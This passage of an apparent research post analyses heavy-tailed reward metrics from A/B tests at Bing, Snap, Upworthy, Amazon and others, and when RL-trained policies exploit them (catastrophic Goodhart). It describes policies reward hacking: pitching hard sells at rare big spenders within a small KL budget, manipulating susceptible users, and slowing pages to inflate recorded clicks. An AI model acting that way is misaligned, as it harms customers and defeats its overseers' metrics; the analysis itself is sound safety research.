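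Such a tail makes averages noisy even in large samples. Wang and Burke simulated a thousand A/A tests, which compare two groups of users who get the same version of a product, so that any difference between them is due to chance. With two million users in each group, chance differences were so large that an A/B test of that size could reliably detect only changes of 7.5% or more in average spending. Larger samples help less than usual. If the tail index is 1.5, the error of an average shrinks with the cube root of the number of users, so halving the error takes eight times as many users instead of four.

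Spending on live streams at the Indian company ShareChat is even more concentrated. Users buy virtual currency and give it to streamers. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* that the top 0.01% of users, or about a hundred people in a test with a million users, dominated the variance of spending.

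One study simulated thousands of A/A tests and divided the difference in average spending by its estimated standard error. With enough data, this ratio should follow a normal distribution. It did not when the tests used between 1% and 20% of the platform's traffic, and the fit became satisfactory only at 50% or more. The tests also raised false alarms in 2% to 4% of cases instead of the expected 5%, because one enormous spender raises the estimated noise along with the difference, so the difference seldom looks significant. At 10% of traffic, a change had to raise average spending by about 136% before a test could reliably detect it.

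These results show how concentrated the spending is, but they do not establish the type of tail. Pokharna and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed or similar to a power law, but a lognormal with a large spread could be just as concentrated.

Part of this inequality exists because some people always spend more than others. To see what remains, we can measure how far each user's spending departs from a prediction for that user. In *STATE*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) used 58 variables to predict users' spending on the Chinese food-delivery platform Meituan. Errors of more than six standard deviations were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, fit the errors better.

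Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who orders dinner for a group of friends and spends far more than usual. In A/A tests, adjusting for the platform's predictions removed about 44% of the variance in the comparison of average spending, and about 55% for the number of orders. So more than half of the variance in spending came from things the platform had not predicted. This is forecast error, which is different from proxy error, because the dinner may well have been worth what the user paid for it.

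Demand varies as much between products as between customers. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues, 2021) analysed 699 randomized trials of changes to Amazon's supply chain, each covering tens of thousands to several million products. In one typical trial, the most popular 20% of products accounted for nearly 80% of demand.

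Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated the tail exponent of the outcome they measured for each product. Across all the trials, the estimates had a mean of 2.32 and a median of 2.15. These are exponents of the density, so the tail index is one lower, at about 1.3 or 1.15. A Pareto distribution in which the top 20% hold exactly 80% of the total has an index of 1.16, so the two findings agree well, though neither is precise. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.79 between trials, and the researchers say only that the exponent for the typical trial is between 1 and 3.

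### Views and shares

Some of the clearest evidence on popularity comes from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots the tails of several metrics for stories that were new or that few people had seen. Each data point is one story.

The distribution of views per story was a straight line on logarithmic axes with a slope of about −1.5, which is a power law with an index of about 1.5. Stories with ten times as many views were about 32 times rarer. The audience is finite, so views have an upper limit and the tail is only effectively heavy, as Shen and colleagues note for engagement metrics in general.

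View time, favourites and sends (a viewer passing the story on to someone) had lighter tails. Their curves bent downwards, as a lognormal's does, and the slope steepened from 3–4 to 6–7 at the highest measurable values. At first, stories with ten times the value were 1,000 to 10,000 times rarer, but further out they were at least a million times rarer. The shares of viewers who finished a story or watched for at least ten seconds behaved like bounded quantities, and few stories came close to the 100% limit.

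The tails in the Snap data are lighter partly because Shen and colleagues averaged engagement over each story's viewers, which evens out differences between people, and had data only on stories the recommender had selected. A story's total sends are its views multiplied by its sends per view. If these two were independent, total sends would have a tail as heavy as the heavier of the two, with an index of about 1.5. A reward based on total sends could therefore have a much heavier tail than one based on sends per viewer.

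Shen and colleagues also have indirect evidence on how much stories differ in their appeal to a single viewer. In a live experiment, they gave two groups of viewers the same recommender but drew new stories from 70% of creators for one group and 10% for the other. Viewers in the 10% group spent 12.3% less time on new stories, sent 16.9% fewer of them and finished 19.0% fewer.

To interpret this, they assume the recommender shows each viewer the best of m candidates. If the value of a candidate has a power-law tail with index α, the value of the best one grows as m^(1/α). Cutting the number of candidates to a seventh therefore leaves (1/7)^(1/α) of that value. The measured losses imply an index of 14.9 for view time, 10.5 for sends and 9.2 for completed stories. With an index of 14.9, having a hundred times as many candidates would raise the value of the best one by only 36%. With the index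 of 1.5 that they found for views, the value would rise 21-fold.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that one comparison cannot establish that the tail is a power law. The estimates were roughly consistent with a separate experiment that hid a random 10% of all stories from each viewer. The predicted loss of view time was 0.7%, and the measured loss was 1.2%, give or take 0.7 points. The estimates were further off when viewers saw new stories from only 2% of creators, with a predicted loss of 21% and a measured loss of 30%.

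### How copying makes a tail heavy

Views can vary much more between stories than view time per viewer does, because views lead to more views. People share stories that others shared with them, and a recommender may show a story to more people once it has drawn an audience.

Suppose a story's views grow at a rate g for as long as it keeps spreading, so that it has e^(gt) views after t hours. Suppose also that stories stop spreading at a constant rate d, so that a share e^(−dt) of them are still spreading after t hours. A story passes x views if it is still spreading at time ln(x)/g, and therefore

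P(views > x) = e^(−d · ln(x)/g) = x^(−d/g).

If copying makes a story's views grow at rate g, and stories stop spreading at rate d, views follow a power law with index d/g. For example, the index is 1.5 if views grow at a rate of 10% an hour and stories stop at a rate of 15% an hour. Without copying, a story might gain a constant r views an hour however popular it already was, and it would then pass x views with probability e^(−dx/r), which is an exponential tail. How long stories spread has the same light-tailed distribution in both cases, so the heavy tail of views comes only from copying.

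Chains of sharing can be modelled more directly. Suppose each person who shares a post leads R others to share it on average, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution. If R is below 1, every chain dies out eventually, and the average chain has 1/(1 − R) shares. That is 10 shares when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. For long chains, the probability of exactly n shares is roughly proportional to

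n^(−3/2) · e^(−n(R − 1 − ln R)).

The second factor eventually makes the tail light, but it has little effect until n reaches about 190 when R is 0.9, or about 20,000 when R is 0.99. Below that, chain lengths roughly follow a power law with a tail index of one half. Making a post 10% more contagious can therefore make the heavy part of the tail a hundred times as long. In practice, the number of people who might be interested also limits how long a chain can get.

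Both models leave out a lot, and the straight line in Snap's data does not prove that copying caused it. Stories may differ widely in appeal, or the recommender may give a few of them most of the exposure. Copying can also increase demand for products, when reviews and bestseller lists steer buyers towards what earlier buyers chose. Copying is less likely to explain spending per customer, where differences in income and in the reason for buying probably matter more.

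### The metrics side by side

The descriptions of the tails below apply to the range that each study covered.

| Metric | Counted per | Ceiling | Tail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | recommendation | one | bounded | by definition |
| Time on a web page | visit | hours in the day | Weibull, heavy on 98.5% of pages | Liu and colleagues |
| Listening time | session | no fixed limit | Weibull, shape of 1 or less for 44% of users | Vasiloudis and colleagues |
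| Short-video watch time | view | video length, unless replayed | light for a given user and video | Zhao and colleagues |
| Time spent hosting live streams | user | hours in the period | very skewed, type unclear | Gong and colleagues |
| Spending at eBay | buyer, over two weeks | buyer's means | Pareto, index between 1 and 2 | Wang and Burke |
| Spending at ShareChat | user | user's means | heavy, similar to a power law | Pokharna and colleagues |
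| Spending at Meituan, compared with prediction | user | user's means | Student's t | Zhou and colleagues |
| Product outcomes at Amazon | product | stock and number of buyers | power law, index about 1.2 to 1.3 | Tripuraneni and colleagues |
| Views at Snap | story | size of the audience | power law, index about 1.5 | Shen and colleagues |
| View time, favourites and sends at Snap | story, averaged over viewers | far above the observed values | close to lognormal | Shen and colleagues |
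| Completion rate at Snap | story | 100% | bounded | Shen and colleagues |

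## Which tails a trained policy can exploit

Customers differ enormously in what they spend, but the shop's assistant can choose only its replies, not who opens a chat. Training can therefore raise average revenue only if some replies bring in more than others, averaged over the customers who might receive them. This means the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards applies to the average reward of each action, and a log of individual purchases can be a poor guide to those averages.

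### The average reward of an action

If m(a) is the average reward after action a, a policy π has an average reward of Σ π(a) · m(a), however widely individual rewards vary around m(a). The tail across actions is the tail of m(a) when the base policy chooses a, and the tail across users is the tail of the rewards when everyone gets the same action. A policy that cannot distinguish between users cannot exploit the tail across users, which only adds noise to its rewards.

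A policy rewarded for shares can exploit a heavy tail in posts' average shares, but not one that comes only from chance. Suppose that on one platform each person who shares a post leads 0.99 others to share it on average, whatever the post. Chains then range from a single share to tens of thousands, but every post averages 100 shares, so the policy can't raise its average reward by choosing different posts. On another platform, this number, R, differs between posts and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A post then averages 1/(1 − R) shares, which exceeds x for a fraction 1/x of posts. This is a power law with an index of 1, and a policy that learned to pick the posts with R closest to 1 could raise its average reward until it ran out of audience.

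A log of single chains would be misleading. For chains of up to about 20,000 shares, the first platform appears to have the heavier tail, even though it has nothing to exploit. Its tail index is roughly one half, while the second platform's is about 1.

A light-tailed log is more reassuring because if the logged rewards are light-tailed, the average rewards of the actions are too. Averaging cannot create extremes that the individual rewards lack, because by Jensen's inequality the mean of e^(s·m(a)) is never larger than the mean of e^(sU).

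### When users respond unpredictably

For language models, the proof by Kwa and colleagues relies on deterministic transitions, meaning that the model's own tokens determine the whole text. A single message, such as an ad or a headline, fits this assumption well because the text is complete before anyone reads it, and the readers' unpredictable responses matter only through their average.

The proof does not apply to a conversation, because the customer writes half of the text. Suppose one conversation in a million ends in a $100,000 order because the customer happens to mention that she is equipping an office. The policy constructed in the proof would make such conversations more common, but the assistant can't make more customers equip offices.

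A weaker version of the argument still works if we treat a whole strategy as one action. A strategy fixes the assistant's reply to everything a customer might say, and its reward is averaged over all the ways customers might respond. A base policy that draws each reply at random in effect draws a strategy at random. The customers' probabilities are the same under the base and trained policies, so they cancel in the divergence. If the average rewards of strategies are heavy-tailed, the original proof applies. But this is a much stronger condition than a heavy tail across conversations, because averaging over customers removes the spread that comes from who they are and what they want.

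### Product changes at Bing

To measure a tail across actions, we need to try each of many actions on many users and then subtract the noise. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) did this with 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of which 1,466 remained after further cleaning. Each experiment compared one change to the product with the existing version, using about 20 million users on average. The main metric was the success rate, the share of a user's searches in which they found what they were looking for, as inferred from their behaviour.

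They assumed that each measured effect was the true effect plus a normal error of known size, and that the true effects followed a Student's t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal its tail index. Because the model accounts for sampling error separately, the index describes how the average effect varies between changes, with most of the noise from users removed.

| Metric | Fitted tail index | Standard deviation of measured effects | Average standard error |
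|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.15 | 0.063% | 0.029% |
| Short-run metric 1 | 1.22 | 0.045% | 0.025% |
| Short-run metric 2 | 0.84 | 0.596% | 0.103% |
| Short-run metric 3 | 1.32 | 0.078% | 0.044% |
| Long-run metric 1 | 4.0 | 0.158% | 0.158% |
| Long-run metric 2 | 3.8 | 0.083% | 0.092% |

All four short-run metrics have an index below 2, which implies infinite variance. The estimate for the main metric changed a little between versions. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, use 1.31, which is close to their benchmark estimate and also below 2. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in the published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, still conclude that simple changes to how Bing tests ideas could make its innovation more productive.

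The two long-run metrics measure overall engagement, and Bing's engineers consider them more important. The measured effects on these metrics were about as spread out as noise alone would make them, so the data contain almost no information about the tail of the true effects. The higher indices for these metrics are therefore little evidence that extreme effects on short-run metrics do not last.

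Even the short-run estimates depend on a few experiments. The largest measured gain in success rate was 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations, while the largest loss was only 0.22%. A few undetected faults could also produce such outliers, which is why the researchers removed every experiment that showed signs of a fault. A Student's t-distribution always has power-law tails, so fitting one cannot show that a power law describes the data better than a lognormal would.

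The fitted power law also cannot hold far into the tail. With the 2019 parameters, about one idea in 10,000 would raise the metric by more than 1.5%, one in 200,000 by more than 15%, and one in four million by more than 150%. If users already succeed in over 40% of their searches, a gain of more than 150% is impossible because it would put the success rate above 100%.

Still, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to a later version of the study quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter. The 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues also cites evidence of heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay. For eBay, it cites researchers who fitted a Student's t-distribution to A/B tests from 2016. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, by Amazon researchers, uses the same distribution to simulate the effects of product changes.

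### Why outliers are easy to find

A heavy tail across actions would matter less if finding the best actions took enormous amounts of data. Azevedo and colleagues explain why it may not. Suppose a company tests each idea on n users and adopts it only if the measured effect is several standard errors above the average. The standard error shrinks with √n, so the company catches true effects above a threshold proportional to 1/√n. If the effects have tail index α, those above a threshold t contribute a total proportional to t^(1 − α). The value of a test is then proportional to

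n^((α − 1)/2).

With a tail index of 1.31, a test with a hundredth as many users keeps about half its value, and the company can test a hundred times as many ideas. With an index of 4, the smaller test would keep only a thousandth of its value. Many small tests are best when the index is below 3, and a few large ones are best when it is above 3.

The formula applies only to small tests, but the calculation for Bing's success rate supports the same conclusion. A test with one million users would have captured 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would have increased the gains by about 18%.

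Reinforcement learning on live users resembles the strategy of running many small tests, because the policy tries many actions and gets little feedback on each. If the average rewards of actions are heavy-tailed and the noise is well behaved, the policy can find the actions with extreme average rewards without measuring ordinary ones accurately. This applies to exploits as much as to extremely valuable actions.

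### Headlines at Upworthy

Bing's experiments tested changes to a product, but a language model's action is usually a message. The closest large set of experiments on single messages comes from Upworthy, an American publisher known for its headlines. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) records 32,487 experiments from 2013 to 2015. Upworthy's editors wrote several packages for each article, usually a headline with an image, and the website showed them to readers at random. The 150,817 packages were shown 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks. A caching fault probably spoiled the randomization between June 2013 and January 2014, so analyses should leave out those months.

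A headline's wording could greatly affect how many readers clicked on it. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) presents an experiment in which 2.9% of readers clicked on a headline promising a cartoon for people who are afraid of gay people. Only 1.0% clicked on another headline for the same article, which was about older brothers. The difference is about six standard errors, so chance can't explain it. In another experiment, the best of three headlines about New York's water got more than twice as many clicks as the worst.

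These two experiments show that large differences occur, but not how often. The tail also ends close to the mean, because a click rate can't exceed 100%. The average click rate in the archive was 1.5%, so a headline that everyone clicked would get 66 times the average rate, whereas a typical Pareto exploit in the earlier examples was worth hundreds of times the mean or more.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* describes how Upworthy and its contemporaries used experiments to arrive at the headline style now known as clickbait. These headlines often relied on a curiosity gap, withholding information that a reader would want. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an early example from Upworthy's founders, who replaced a video's plain caption, "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video then attracted 17 million views. Simple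 wording also helped headlines succeed, according to *Reading dies in complexity*, which used the Upworthy archive as one of its sources.

Some of the 17 million views came from people sharing the video with each other, rather than directly from the caption. But the example illustrates how much the choice of reward matters. A better caption can improve clicks per showing only by a limited factor. If the reward is total views, the caption also affects how contagious the video is, and a small increase in R can multiply the audience. The reward would then have a much heavier tail across the same set of captions.

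A policy could exploit such differences more easily if it could predict them. Ye and colleagues found that people did no better than chance at picking the catchier of two headlines, even when the data showed a clear difference. In experiments with several headlines, GPT-4 picked the winner 38–40% of the time and a small model trained on Upworthy's data did so 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Newer models may do better. A model that predicts poorly has to learn from the clicks, which makes it more vulnerable to luck.

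### What carries over to a trained policy

The theorem depends on how often the base policy would choose each action, and engineers' ideas are an uncertain guide to that. Engineers propose changes they expect to help, and few would propose lying to users. A language model may occasionally produce a lie, a threat or a flattering appeal, so its actions could include extremes that Bing's experiments did not. Azevedo and colleagues also left out changes that affected only a small set of searches, and they measured averages over millions of people. A message written for one person could affect that person far more.

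Effect sizes also depend on the product. Bing is mature, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to newer products, where changes can have much larger effects. *The inequality of A/B testing* describes a company whose redesigned website converted 50% more visitors into sales leads, although the leads were of lower quality.

The Bing results, however, provide little support for the most worrying part of the theorem, in which a policy gains a great deal while hardly changing. The effects of the ideas are heavy-tailed compared with each other, but all of them are small compared with the metric itself. Suppose a base policy used the best kind of idea, which raises the metric by 1.5%, once in 10,000 times. To gain the full 1.5%, the trained policy would have to use it every time, at a divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Using it 1% of the time would gain only 0.015%.

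A heavy tail in treatment effects is therefore weak evidence of danger for metrics with a low ceiling, such as clicks and success rates. Total views, shares and revenue have much higher ceilings. Snap's experiments on stories suggest that the heaviness of the tail here also depends on the unit measured, with a tail index of about 1.5 for total views but about 15 for the time each viewer spends on a story.

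### When the policy can recognize big spenders

So far the policy has treated all users alike. But a real assistant may see a customer's past orders, location or first message, and can use this information to treat customers differently. The tail across users then matters again, because the KL divergence in training is averaged over the situations the policy encounters.

Suppose the assistant changes its behaviour towards only one customer in 10,000. For those customers, it diverges from the original policy by 10 nats, enough to turn a sales pitch with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. The average divergence is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 nats, which is practically undetectable. At ShareChat, the top 0.01% of users dominate the variance in spending, and their past purchases would probably identify many of them.

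A penalty on the divergence does not prevent this. If p(x) is the frequency of a context x, such as a type of customer, training maximizes

Σ p(x) · [average reward in x − β · KL in x].

A context's frequency multiplies both its reward and its penalty, so the best behaviour in a context does not depend on how rare it is. With β at $100 per nat, a pitch that takes 10 nats of divergence incurs a $1,000 penalty. That rules out the pitch if it would bring in another $50 from an ordinary customer, but not if it would bring in another $50,000 from a company buyer. A penalty strict enough for ordinary customers barely restrains the policy where the most money is at stake. A limit on the average divergence has the same weakness, because the policy gains most by using the allowed divergence on the biggest customers.

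Unlike in the theorem, the gain has a limit, because the assistant cannot make big spenders more common. If spending follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, the top 0.01% of customers account for 4.6% of revenue, so doubling their spending raises average revenue by 4.6%. If everyone spent the same, doubling the spending of 0.01% of customers would raise it by only 0.01%. In this example, the heavy tail across users makes the gain from a narrowly targeted exploit about 460 times as large.

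Users' susceptibility to manipulation can matter as much as their wealth. Language models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate only susceptible users, as a later section describes.

### Lucky actions and the winner's curse

A heavy tail across users can distort training even when the policy cannot tell users apart. Training has to estimate each action's average reward from a limited number of outcomes. The action with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly by luck, so its estimate tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

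Even ordinary noise can make the best-scoring option look better than it is. An Upworthy package received about 3,600 showings on average, so its measured click rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. If an editor tested five equally good headlines, the one with the highest click rate would typically appear about 16% better than average.

Heavy-tailed outcomes make the effect much larger. Suppose the assistant tries 10,000 equally good replies on 100 customers each, and spending follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of $1, so the true average for every reply is $3. The biggest spender among the million customers typically spends around $10,000, which adds about $100 to the measured average of the reply that customer received. That reply then looks more than 30 times as good as it is. If spending were exponential with the same mean, the best-looking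 reply would appear to be worth about $4.30.

Whether to believe an extreme result depends on whether true effects or measurement errors have the heavier tail. In the 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues study Bing, where the true effects of changes are heavy-tailed and the noise is normal. For a measured gain of 0.054%, their best estimate of the true gain is only about 0.010%, because most such results are luck. For a measured gain of 0.081%, it is about 0.050%. Large outliers need less correction because normal noise rarely produces them.

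With spending data the opposite can happen, because a single customer can produce an outlier. If the sampling noise has a heavier tail than the actions' average rewards, the top-ranked actions are little better than random ones. This has the same mathematical form as catastrophic Goodhart under selection, with an action's average reward in place of true utility and sampling noise in place of proxy error. The policy wastes divergence on arbitrary changes, but a reply that ranks highly by chance is usually no more harmful than the base policy's other replies.

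Fresh data can correct much of this. A second test on 100 new customers would almost certainly show that the luckiest reply was ordinary. The 2019 overview describes a related method from Facebook's researchers, who randomly split each experiment in half and use the result from one half to predict the other.

But new data arrive only for actions that the policy still takes. In the Pareto example, half the customers spend less than $1.60 although the mean is $3, so a reply that by chance was never shown to a big spender looks worse than it is. If training makes that reply rare, the mistake may take a long time to correct. Effects also change over time. A trial measures an effect only for the time at which it ran, as Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA-Time*, which uses the Upworthy archive to test methods for carrying results from one period to another.

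More importantly, fresh data correct errors in estimates of average U but don't reduce the difference between U and V. If a hard sell really brings in more money, new tests will keep confirming that it does.

### How far into the tail a deployment reaches

Large deployments produce values that would not appear in any trial before launch. The table gives the value that one in N draws exceeds for a standard normal, a lognormal whose logarithm is standard normal, and a Pareto with minimum 1 and index 1.5.

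| One draw in | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 22 | 100 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 116 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 400 | 1 million |

Going from a thousand draws to a billion roughly doubles the typical largest value from the normal distribution, but multiplies it by 18 for the lognormal and by 10,000 for the Pareto. A trial with a thousand conversations could therefore give a fair picture of a normally distributed reward but miss nearly everything that matters about a Pareto-distributed one.

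A rare, very large reward can also dominate learning when it occurs. If one conversation in a batch of 1,000 has a reward of one million and the others average 3, that reward is more than 300 times the sum of the others.

The number of draws that matters differs between the two tails. Upworthy's experiments sampled the tail across users 538 million times but the tail across actions only 150,817 times, once for each package. For a recommender with a fixed catalogue, more users mean more data on the same items, so luck gradually averages out.

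A language model that writes a new reply for every customer samples the tail of texts and the tail of customers at the same rate. After a billion conversations, it may have tried a billion different texts, including some very unusual ones. But it has seen the result of each text only once, so it cannot tell from one enormous sale whether the text or the customer was exceptional. It can learn the difference only from features that many texts share, such as a pushy tone or a false deadline. Over many conversations, luck tends to cancel out, and training keeps raising the probability of features that reliably bring in more money.

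## Whether extreme metric values reflect real value or error

A $100,000 order won by the shop's assistant adds the same logged revenue whether it was the most useful sale of the year or the worst case of overselling. The extremes of a heavy-tailed metric may therefore come from real value (V), from error (X), or from V in some cases and X in others.

### When value and error both have heavy tails

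Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.5. If they add up to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 3,200 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. If V and X are instead standard normal and add up to 10, an even split is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, places the boundary between these two patterns at the exponential distribution.

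Under heavy tails, then, nearly every extreme result is either almost all value or almost all error. The probability that U exceeds a high threshold t is roughly P(V > t) + P(X > t), and value accounts for a share of about

P(V > t) / [P(V > t) + P(X > t)].

Now suppose V has an index of 2 and X has an index of 1.5, both still with a minimum of 1. V exceeds 100 once in 10,000 outcomes and X once in 1,000. Value therefore accounts for one in 11 of the results above 100, or about 9%. The table compares this with a lighter-tailed V.

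| Threshold for U | Share due to value, V index 2 | Average V | Share due to value, V index 3 | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 2 | | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9% | 20 | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 0.0001% | 1.5 |

With an index of 2, the average V keeps rising even though errors cause almost all the extremes, because real successes grow in size faster than they become rarer. If the two indices differ by d, the share of extremes due to value falls in proportion to t^(−d), while the size of each success grows in proportion to t. The contribution of successes to the average V is therefore proportional to t^(1−d), so it grows without limit when d is below one and shrinks to zero when d is above one. This agrees with the theorem in Thomas and Kwa's essay that catastrophic Goodhart occurs when the ratio of the two tails grows faster than linearly.

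El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same case through the correlation between U and V among the top scores. This correlation approaches one if value has the heavier tail. They conclude that if error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative before fading to zero. But the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only when the indices differ by more than one. When the difference is smaller, the correlation stays positive as it fades, consistent with the rising average in the table.

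These calculations favor the metric by assuming that V stays at its usual level when X is large, so a large error does no harm. At a threshold of 100, an average loss of only 22 for each extreme value caused by error would reduce the average of 20 to zero.

If the indices are equal, the share of extreme results due to value is the same at every threshold and depends only on the relative scales of V and X. With an index of 1.5 and V at twice the scale of X, V produces 2.8 times as many extremes as X, or 74% of the total. With other heavy-tailed distributions, value's share can fall as the threshold rises. If both quantities follow a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5, and the scale is 0.5 for V and 1 for X, value accounts for about 2% of the results above 100 and about 0.03% of those above 400.

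### Whether theory can predict the outcome

Nobody has measured the tail index of V for a real product, so the indices in these examples are guesses. When a reader of Kwa's online post about the KL penalty theorem asked what happens if both value and error are heavy-tailed, Kwa answered that the result could be almost anything. The KL penalty can be equally small for policies that get extreme rewards from error and for policies that get them from real value, so it rules out neither. He added that if value and error are independent and optimization means selection above a threshold, extreme rewards come mostly from whichever has the heavier tail, unless the two tails are very similar. For power laws that exception is quite wide, since the average V keeps rising with the threshold whenever the indices are within one of each other.

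Kwa expected error to have the heavier tail. The reader expected both tails to be extremely heavy and about equally so, and concluded that without independence the theory could be used to justify nearly any outcome but not to predict one. When asked why, Kwa said that Goodhart's law is common in practice, and that most institutions cope only because people notice when a metric stops tracking what they care about and fix it. He also cited reinforcement learning systems that reach very high scores by exploiting their rewards. He acknowledged that errors might stay smaller than value if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept learning from new data.

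The reader was right about the theory. Kwa's examples are also a biased sample, because people write more often about metrics that went wrong than about metrics whose highest values were real. But his practical advice doesn't depend on the forecast. He would not train an AI to maximize a fixed heavy-tailed reward, because the outcome would then depend mainly on how good the results with enormous errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave the case of two dependent heavy tails unsolved and call for empirical work on how often such tails occur in real applications.

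### A ranking fault at Bing

The clearest example of an extreme value that was almost all error comes from a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results, described in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both metrics were closely related to the company's main goals for Bing, which were its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

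People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors. Azevedo and colleagues found that outlying effects on Bing's metrics are usually real effects on those metrics, and the increase in searches and ad clicks was real too. The error came from using that month's revenue to measure the value of a satisfied user.

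To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

users × sessions per user × queries per session.

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session should usually fall if people find answers quickly, although they can also fall because people gave up. Sessions per user should rise when people are satisfied enough to come back, and Bing made this metric a key part of its main criterion. Rewarding the total number of queries would have rewarded an increase in queries per session, which is usually a bad sign, as well as an increase in sessions per user.

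Large gains in revenue are not always like this. In the same paper, a redesigned search box on Microsoft's property site raised revenue by almost 10% because more visitors clicked through to its partners. Bing's blog describes an experiment that added extra links to ads. The first version raised revenue but worsened the measures of user experience. Bing then showed fewer ads per query to make room for the links, and the change still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users. Because both versions raised revenue, Bing needed the measures of user experience to tell them apart.

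### Twyman's law and figures that are simply wrong

An extreme figure may also misreport what happened. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) cites Twyman's law, a statisticians' rule of thumb that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The paper applies it to a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%. The old page had 3 successes among 82 visitors and the new one had 12 among 75. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had never seen a gain close to that size in tens of thousands of tests at four large companies. They estimate that the test had about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. With so low a chance, a significant result would have a 63% risk of being a false alarm even if a third of all ideas work.

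In a more recent case, a marketing study reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised click rates by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, replicated the test on three commercial websites with about two to three million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero. They also describe a test of rounded corners on Wikimedia's donation box, where donations seemed to fall by 15%. The cause was a bug in how the software assigned visitors to the two versions or recorded them.

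New data would correct most of these mistakes during training. A recording fault that depends on the system's action is more dangerous. In another experiment from the 2012 paper, extra code that ran when users clicked a search result slowed the page slightly, but the number of recorded clicks went up. Browsers can lose the record of a click if they move to the next page too soon, so the delay probably allowed more records to arrive. A policy rewarded for clicks could learn to slow pages down, and new data would reinforce the mistake because each test would show more recorded clicks.

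### Automated accounts and fraud

A click by a computer program counts as much as a person's but is worth nothing to the designers. Programs can also exceed human limits on activity, because they don't sleep and one operator can run thousands of accounts. If one account in 1,000 is automated and generates a thousand times as much activity as the average person, automated accounts produce about half of all activity. Sales are harder to fake because somebody has to pay, but a purchase with a stolen card adds to revenue until the bank reverses it.

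Media Matters, summarizing The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), reports that unusually active Facebook accounts were far more partisan than ordinary ones and more likely to behave suspiciously. Under Facebook's metrics, an account that reacted to 1,500 items had more influence on the ranking than one that reacted to 15. Suspicious behaviour doesn't prove that an account is automated, so this is weak evidence about how much of the extreme activity was fake.

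Fraud matters for training only if the policy's actions affect how much fraud there is. If a recommender can't influence automated accounts, their activity only makes its reward noisier. But a recommender can exploit the metric by learning to promote whatever those accounts promote, and the fraudsters have a reason to help it do so.

### How closely success follows quality

Genuine popularity can still be a poor measure of merit. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and were randomly divided into eight "worlds" that developed separately.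 The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that did not see download counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made both effects stronger. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were also the hardest to predict. So the highest download counts mostly went to good songs, but the size of a hit was a poor guide to how much better the song was.

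Measuring quality by popularity is a limitation because a song that only a few people love would score badly. Salganik and colleagues also think social influence is far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and the media add to it.

The differences between worlds are luck, which a policy can't exploit in the long run, but a real platform sees only one world. A recommender trained on that world's download counts would learn partly from quality and partly from luck, and would then promote the winners, including the lucky ones. It could also raise a mediocre song's downloads by making the song look popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters showed people an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

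### What users report about the top of a metric

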